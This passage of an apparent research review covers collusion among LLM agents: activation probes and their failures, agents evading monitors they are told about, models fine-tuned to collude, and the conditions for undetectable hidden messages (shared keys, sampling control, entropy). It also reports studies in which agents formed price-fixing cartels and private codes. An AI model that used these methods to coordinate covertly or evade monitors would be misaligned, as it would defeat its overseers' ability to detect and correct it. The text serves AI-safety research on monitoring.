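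In the first row, the probe trained by the NARCBench method did no better than chance at distinguishing agents that colluded from agents that refused the offer. A detector based on a different published design had the same fault, flagging 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

The perfect score in the second row is misleading. The refusers' prompts also contained a note that they had declined, and the probe could use it. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, the note and the private conversation, and rescored the same messages, most of the difference disappeared. Removing them also gave the probe unfamiliar input, which may have lowered its score, but this can't fully explain the drop because the probe trained on free choices kept more of its accuracy after the same change. Repeat tests with two other models and a code-review task still gave AUCs of 0.75 to 0.80, so the instruction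 accounts for much of the signal but not all of it.

Some colluders also received the instruction but did not act on it. The probe in the second row flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the colluders acted. An overseer who punished every agent this probe flagged would punish many that had only read the instruction.

Mohsin and Rahman found another flaw in how researchers had scored such monitors. If a test includes the final vote, a rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option has an AUC of 0.99 without using activations. NARCBench's committee tasks include the vote. The same rule detects nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still prevent the harm.

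### How much a probe would add to a text monitor

The probe trained on free choices caught at most 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1% when scored before the vote. More training examples did not improve it. Its worst mistakes involved agents that had privately agreed on something harmless.

This would still help the overseer in the earlier hypothetical case of 1,000 pairs of sellers. The text monitor left 955 pairs with a clean record, and 55 of them were colluding. If the probe worked equally well on those 955 pairs, it would catch about 25 of the colluding pairs and wrongly flag 9 honest ones. The chance that a pair with a clean record is colluding would fall from just under 6% to about 3%.

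If collusion is rare, a larger share of the probe's alarms would be false. Among 100,000 pairs of which 100 collude, the same probe would catch 45 and wrongly flag about 1,000, or about 22 honest pairs for every colluding pair it caught. An overseer could use such alarms to choose which pairs to investigate, perhaps by replaying their messages, but not to decide which to ban.

Text monitors did worse in these committees, partly because the messages often contained little to find. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued publicly for the chosen option before the vote. Most of those silent attempts failed. Only 19% of successful attempts were silent, because colluders on a committee usually have to persuade somebody. Sellers don't, since each can raise its own price without anyone else's consent.

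Probes can also miss what a text monitor finds easily. Mohsin and Rahman applied their probe to conversations released by Shi and colleagues, in which agents colluded without being instructed to and said so openly. The probe did no better than chance, while a simple classifier based only on which words appeared had an AUC of 0.89. An overseer with access to both the messages and the activations should therefore check both.

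### Goals trained into a model

If an agent learned to collude in training, it may have no instruction for a probe to recognise. Mohsin and Rahman imitated this by fine-tuning a model on colluders' replies, with the instruction to collude removed. The retrained agents voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time when given an ordinary honest prompt. For comparison, they also trained other agents on honest agents' replies.

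The probe that had relied heavily on the instruction separated the two kinds of agent almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.995. It did nearly as well on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the option. Mohsin and Rahman suggest that the probe responds to an active goal of colluding that the agent has not rejected, whether the goal came from a prompt or from training. They can't exclude the simpler explanation that it picks up some other trace of the colluders' replies.

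Despite its high AUC, the probe was not usable as an alarm. At the threshold the researchers had set to give a 1% false alarm rate, it flagged at least 21% of the runs with honest agents. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms in this test, but it caught only 14% of the runs with retrained colluders.

A developer can run a similar check before release to find out whether somebody has trained a model to hide information. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) reports that probes identified such models with up to 33% higher accuracy than traditional detection methods. As with the probes for collusion, the developer needs examples to train the probes on, and a model trained in an unfamiliar way may have different internal activations from those examples.

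### Agents that know about the probe

Agents may control their activations less easily than their behaviour, but Mohsin and Rahman's results only partly support this. Their monitor caught 87% of attempts when the agents did not know about it. The rate fell to 71% when the researchers told the agents that a monitor was reading their internal states, and to 55% when the researchers also told the colluders to evade it.

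Detection fell mostly because every agent's score dropped, including the honest agents' scores. False alarms almost disappeared, and lowering the threshold recovered much of the lost detection. However, these agents had only a prompt to help them. An agent trained against the probe might do much better, and neither research team has tested one.

There is some evidence that colluders need the internal state that the probe measures. When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from the colluders' activations as they wrote, the colluders succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction made no such difference. If colluding depends on this state, an agent that learns to suppress it may become worse at colluding. But the effect was moderate, so the agents evidently had other ways to pursue the goal.

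### Agents with different owners

To use a probe on a group, an overseer needs the activations of every agent in it. Mohsin and Rahman note that this rules out systems built on closed models, which return only text to customers. In the coffee-grinder example, even the shops may not have the activations, because each may rent its model from a developer. Tests of ability are easier to arrange when agents have different owners, since anyone who can send an agent messages can ask it to hide one.

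The developers might not have to hand over activations, which could reveal a customer's private data. Peak Suspicion and Deception Split need only one number from each agent, so each developer could run an agreed probe and report the score. But Rose and colleagues had to train a separate probe for every model, and someone would have to put the scores on a common scale. The alarm threshold would also need adjusting for each kind of work. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code review, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other.

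Activation Alignment separated the blackjack sessions perfectly in one model, but it would not work for two shops with different models. It compares activations directly, and a given position in one model's activations has no counterpart in another's.

A developer or shop could also report a false score. Trusted hardware might be able to certify that the agreed probe ran on the right agent, much as Tailor's protocol certifies messages. The platform would probably have to make this a condition of trading, as with access to the agents' prompts and seeds. These problems do not arise when one company runs all the agents itself, as OpenAI did in July 2026. It could read the activations of all 1,200 without asking anyone's permission.

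## Whether future agents will meet the theorems' conditions

The second step of the pessimistic argument, that capable agents can use undetectable schemes, depends on more than the agents' ability. Developers decide how much control agents have over their own output, task designers decide how freely agents may write, and overseers decide whether to do more than read the messages. The agents must also want to collude and find a partner they can trust, which the theorems take for granted.

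### A shared key

Zamir's scheme needs a secret key that both agents hold and the monitor does not. An owner that runs both agents can make such a key hard to hide by reading everything the agents store or share. Copies of one model also share their weights, but those are not secret from a developer that can run the model. When the agents have different owners, neither owner can inspect both. Two shop owners who want higher prices could put the same key in both agents' instructions, even if the agents were unsophisticated.

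Agents without a key could try to choose the same code independently. Motwani and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose an elaborate scheme that a copy of itself would also choose, without any contact between them. The copies agreed 20% of the time at a sampling temperature of zero and 16% at a temperature of one. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may well do better. With five independent attempts at 20% each, agents would agree at least once about two times in three, though they would need some way to tell that they had succeeded.

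In Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's keyless result, agents can establish a key during the conversation. *How to Subvert Backdoored Encryption* (2018) had already proved that two parties can communicate covertly even if an adversary decrypts all their encrypted messages, provided there is a way to exchange keys using messages that look random.

Developers therefore can't count on agents lacking a shared key to keep them from hiding messages. Developers can still make a key exchange fail, since it works only if both agents follow the same procedure without mistakes and each receives what the other sent. An overseer that rewords the messages would probably leave the agents with different keys.

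### Control over the wording

The sender also has to know how likely an honest agent would be to write each possible message, and have some influence over which one is sent. Whoever runs the model controls access to both. A developer that rents out a model can keep the probabilities to itself, make the random draws on its own servers and return only the finished text. Greater intelligence would not help an agent see or change those draws. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines can give its agent access to the probabilities and the draws, and an agent could also gain that access by tampering with the software.

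An agent that doesn't control how its words are sampled still has some influence over them, because it can draft a remark, reconsider it and send a different version. Agents will probably do more of this as they take on longer jobs. But matching the honest distribution by judgement alone is much harder than writing a remark that sounds natural. Without access to the probabilities, even a very capable agent may be limited to imperfect schemes that can be detected in a long record of messages.

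The schemes also depend on reliable computation, which a language model may not manage by itself, but tools can supply what a model lacks.

### Freedom in the task

Entropy is the condition of the theorems that economic pressure is most likely to satisfy. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that AI agents need free-form communication to handle many kinds of task, and that it distinguishes modern systems of agents from older ones with rigid protocols. As agents take over work that nobody can specify in advance, they will need to write each other long messages on unforeseen subjects.

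Colluders would need little of this freedom. The OpenAI agents, for example, posted about 520 messages an hour on their message board, each with roughly 1,000 bits. If they had freely chosen only a thousandth of those bits, they could still have sent 520 hidden bits an hour, enough for four 128-bit keys.

Task designers control this condition, but tightening it reduces the useful work agents can do unless they only exchange routine data. A designer can also split a job so that one agent does the open-ended part and sends the others only its conclusion, in a fixed form.

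### A monitor that only reads

Agents can't make an overseer stay passive, but practical constraints might. A marketplace may have no right to inspect the sellers' agents, and the volume of messages may make replays too expensive. Good security practice can also restrict the overseer. Firms have sound reasons to make their agents sign messages, since a signature protects against forgery and tampering, but a platform that rewords a signed message invalidates the signature. In his note on confinement, Schroeder de Witt describes a trade-off in which authentication makes agents more secure in some ways and harder to observe in others.

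Platforms can avoid some of this by writing their role into the rules from the start. For example, a marketplace could require sellers to send it signed messages, which it would reword and then sign itself. Adding this step would be much harder after thousands of firms have connected their agents.

### Agents told to collude and agents rewarded for it

Agents might collude because someone tells them to, because they gain from it, or on their own initiative. There is plenty of evidence for the first case. In the committee votes, the blackjack games and the test with pictures, the researchers gave the agents the goal and measured how well they pursued it. These experiments are most relevant where a person wants the collusion, such as a shop owner who tells a pricing agent to cooperate with a rival. A regulator can then fine the owner as it would any other member of a cartel.

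Rewards can have a similar effect even when the instructions forbid it. Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Despite Instructions*, set up a game in which a security provider's agent knew which of four network connections was malicious. It was instructed to keep this confidential and to report only what was in a public document. A customer's agent chose which connection to block, and both agents scored if it chose correctly. Nobody told them to collude or gave them a code.

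Over repeated rounds, some pairs of models developed a private understanding despite the text monitor, while others did not. The researchers did not retrain the models during the game, so the agents could rely only on their instructions, their own history and a shared score. Training can create similar pressure, as in the work on models trained against an overseer that Anwar and colleagues cite.

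The experiment does not show that the messages were undetectable in the theorems' sense, because the monitor judged each message separately and could not see the history of the game. The customer agent also relied heavily on memory to understand the messages. When the researchers removed its history, it chose correctly about a quarter of the time, no better than guessing. Keeping only the last eight rounds preserved most of its accuracy, so an overseer that wants to disrupt such a code by clearing memory has to leave fewer than eight rounds.

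### Agents that begin unprompted

*Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* reports that all the models tested used a messaging channel to form cartels, though nothing in their prompts suggested it. The agents negotiated price floors, enforced them and took turns at the profitable trades. But they were trading in an auction, so they presumably had an incentive to raise prices. They negotiated in readable messages, which a text monitor could have caught.

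The evidence is less clear when agents have cooperative tasks. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "unprompted collusion" for agents that received ordinary cooperative instructions but behaved as if they had a competing goal. They acknowledge inferring collusion from behaviour rather than intent. In a sample message between two such agents, one says which poster job it will take and suggests that the two avoid duplicating work. Most people would call that teamwork, even if the private conversation gave the pair an advantage over the rest of the team.

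*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard by testing whether agents choose to collude even after being told explicitly that it would be unfair to others. The warning rules out the possibility that they collude only because nobody pointed out the unfairness.

None of these studies describes agents adopting a provably undetectable scheme on their own initiative. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues say that systems of agents make the threats in their survey possible, but that these threats are "not yet widely observed in practice". There is therefore good evidence that agents will collude openly when it benefits them, but much weaker evidence that they will make the effort to hide it perfectly.

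Agents that collude openly could start hiding their messages once overseers punish open collusion, as Motwani and colleagues' model suggests. Their behavior when nobody stops them is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave under strict monitoring.

### Finding a partner and trusting it

A seller that wants to fix prices has to find out whether another seller is willing, and asking openly is risky. In Google DeepMind's experiment, 24 of the 100 agents objected to the cheating. If each agent in a market had a 24% chance of reporting a proposal, a seller that approached five others would have about a one-in-four chance of not being reported.

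Hiding the proposal lowers the risk, but an agent that responds may be working for the overseer. The keyless procedure lets a seller establish a secret with whichever agent is at the other end of the conversation, but the seller can't learn from the procedure whether that agent will keep it.

Schroeder de Witt argues that authentication will end this kind of test, since an overseer can't pose as a partner whose signature it can't forge. That would protect agents that already know whom they want to talk to. It would help much less with strangers, because a signature proves who sent a message but doesn't show whether the sender is loyal. A regulator could still arrange for a real shop's agent to pretend to collude and report what it learned, as the police do with informants.

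Repeated contact makes partners easier to find. In another of their experiments, Dineen and colleagues had one agent choose among four ready-made sentences and another try to infer a private value from the choice, with no monitor involved. After 24 rounds, six of nine pairings of models did better than chance. Differences between models sometimes hindered this. GPT-5.6 Sol learned to interpret Claude Sonnet 5's choices, but Sonnet did not learn to interpret Sol's.

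When the researchers asked separate copies of Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather, the copies tended to choose the same order before they had met. An owner that runs many copies of one model should assume that they can settle on a convention more easily than agents without shared expectations. This advantage was not essential, though. When the researchers made the sender use a conflicting order, the receiver was wrong every time at first but had learned the new order by the eighth round.

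### Whether capability favours the colluders

Schroeder de Witt argues that the agents most able to collude are also the most useful. Tools let agents build covert channels. Planning and an understanding of other minds help them signal to each other. Scientific skill helps them discover ways to hide messages, and programming skill helps them implement those methods. Developers want agents to have all these abilities for ordinary work, and removing them would make the product worse.

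He accepts that overseers will improve too, but thinks agents' gains will matter more, leaving overseers in a weaker position. A better overseer can interpret messages more accurately, test agents more cleverly and remove more of a channel's capacity. Agents can respond by obscuring what they mean, authenticating their messages, and using whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact.

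Some evidence supports this. Dineen and colleagues note that Sol, the most capable model they tested, reliably formed private understandings, and they suggest that some models may have crossed a capability threshold. But they tested so few models that capability is hard to separate from other differences, such as how strictly each model follows an instruction to keep something confidential.

The argument leaves out a limit on what colluders can gain. Once hidden messages have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, more skill can't make them harder to detect in the text. More skill also can't raise the rate of hidden communication above the entropy that the task allows. Beyond these limits, extra ability mainly helps agents decide what to send and what to do with it. An overseer faces no such limit in its other work. It can get better at predicting which facts would do the most harm,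 keeping them away from agents that don't need them, and checking prices, code and decisions before they cause damage.

Overseers may also have access that agents lack. A developer can copy an agent, replay its conversations, erase its memory and read its activations. The NARCBench probes were well short of reliable on unfamiliar tasks, but they used evidence from activations, which a text monitor doesn't have.

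Schroeder de Witt replies that reading a model's internal state works only if the overseer can interpret it, and he cites work showing that deliberate obfuscation can prevent this. That is a serious problem if somebody has tampered with the model or trained it against the probe, but it is less clear that an agent could obfuscate its own internal state in the middle of a job. His argument therefore seems strongest when the overseer can see only text, and considerably weaker when the overseer is a developer that runs the agents and is willing to inspect their internal states.

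He also suggests that overseers might control what agents know in common, as well as whom they may contact and what data they may use. For example, a platform might stop agents from learning which other agents are handling the same case. He concedes it is far from clear what tools could do this in general.

### The case for varied systems

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, is more optimistic. In a 2022 essay, which he restated with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that highly capable AI systems will not inevitably collude against people, and that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for systems that nobody trusts.

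His proposal resembles an organisation with separate departments. Several AI systems propose competing plans, and others look for flaws in them. People choose a plan with advice from further systems. Specialised agents then carry out small parts of it, while still other systems monitor progress. The systems differ in their training, information and goals, and they can communicate only through a few channels the designers have chosen. Each runs on a fixed model and doesn't remember earlier tasks.

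Drexler expects collusion to become harder as the number and variety of participants grow, provided that a single defector is enough to ruin it. Suppose ten critics review a dangerous plan, and each has a 20% chance of exposing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one exposes the plan is about 89%. If all ten are copies that always make the same decision, the chance stays at 20%. Variety matters here because it makes the critics' decisions more independent.

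Some of the evidence supports him. In Dineen and colleagues' game, the customer's agent could not use the private understanding if it had no memory. In the pricing experiments, pairing a language model with a different kind of learning algorithm prevented sustained collusion. Nakamura and colleagues found that auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records each reduced collusion significantly.

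Critics doubt that sufficiently capable systems would remain divided. If all of them would gain from cooperating, they might predict one another's actions and act together without exchanging a message. Using models from different companies offers less protection than it seems to, because they learn from much of the same public text and may reason in similar ways. Drexler can answer that cooperating is risky for a system that doesn't know which others exist, what they want or whether one of them gains by exposing the rest. Neither side has tested its claim on systems as capable as the ones it has in mind.

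A more immediate problem is that many kinds of collusion need only two participants. A dangerous plan has to get past every critic, so one honest critic can stop it. But an agent passing on a password needs only one willing receiver, and if the message is undetectable, a hundred honest agents could read it without noticing anything. Drexler's argument is better suited to systems whose agents check each other's answers than to systems whose agents hold secret information.

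Drexler's design also gives up some of what customers want from agents. An agent without memory can't learn how a colleague works, and a team built from many different models costs more to develop and maintain than a team of copies. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually can combine into an unsafe system. Drexler claims that a trustworthy system can be built from untrustworthy agents. Both claims can be true, and both imply that safety depends on how designers connect the agents. It is unclear whether developers will pay for variety and restricted memory when identical agents with a shared notebook are cheaper.

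### Three deployments

The conditions combine differently in different systems. The table gives a rough judgement for three of them.

| Condition | Copies of one model under one owner | Agents of different owners on an open network | Agents confined to fixed forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key or a way to agree on one | Plausible, though the owner can inspect what the agents share | Plausible, especially if the owners arrange it | Possible, but of little use |
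| Control over the wording | Only if the owner allows it or the agents tamper with the software | Depends on each agent's owner | Mostly absent |
| Enough entropy | Usually, in open-ended work | Usually, in free negotiation | Very little, except in answers that nobody can check |
| A passive monitor | Only if the owner chooses to be passive | Often | No, if a filter rewrites the messages |
| A motive | Depends on the agents' goals and rewards | Often, where the owners would profit | Unchanged by the forms |
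| A willing partner | Comparatively easy to find | Hard among strangers, easier with repeated contact | Hard to approach through the forms |

Copies under one owner can coordinate most easily. They share expectations, often work on similar tasks and may want the same things, as the agents on OpenAI's message board did. But the owner controls nearly everything else that the theorems require. It can keep the sampling software out of the agents' reach, read their memories and activations, and replay any conversation that looks odd. If the copies still collude undetectably, the owner probably didn't use some of these powers.

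Agents that help to develop AI are a likely exception. They may work on the same software that runs and monitors them, so an owner can't assume that the sampling process is beyond the agents' control. The software that supervises such agents needs to run on a separate system from the one they work on. It would also be sensible to use a different model as the supervisor, since a copy of the agents' own model may share their point of view.

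On an open network, whether agents meet the conditions depends heavily on whether their owners are part of the scheme. Two dishonest shops can give their agents a key, control over sampling and an instruction to raise prices. The platform sees only text, so all the conditions can hold at once, and the argument that monitoring is futile is strongest here. But the shop owners could also telephone each other, so a hidden channel between their agents mainly gives them speed and a record that looks innocent, and the platform can still audit their prices.

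If the firms that own the agents are honest and only the agents want to collude, the agents face more obstacles. They have only the access their firms give them, and they must approach unfamiliar agents that may report them while avoiding their own firm's notice. An honest firm can also agree to let the platform replay its agent's conversations, though the platform can't easily tell honest firms from dishonest ones.

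Agents confined to fixed forms are the furthest from meeting the theorems' conditions. Becoming more capable would do little to change that, because the limits that Pandey and colleagues proved for a canonical interface hold for any sender, with or without a key. These agents could still signal through whatever the form can't control, such as answers that only the seller can verify and prices that both sellers can see.
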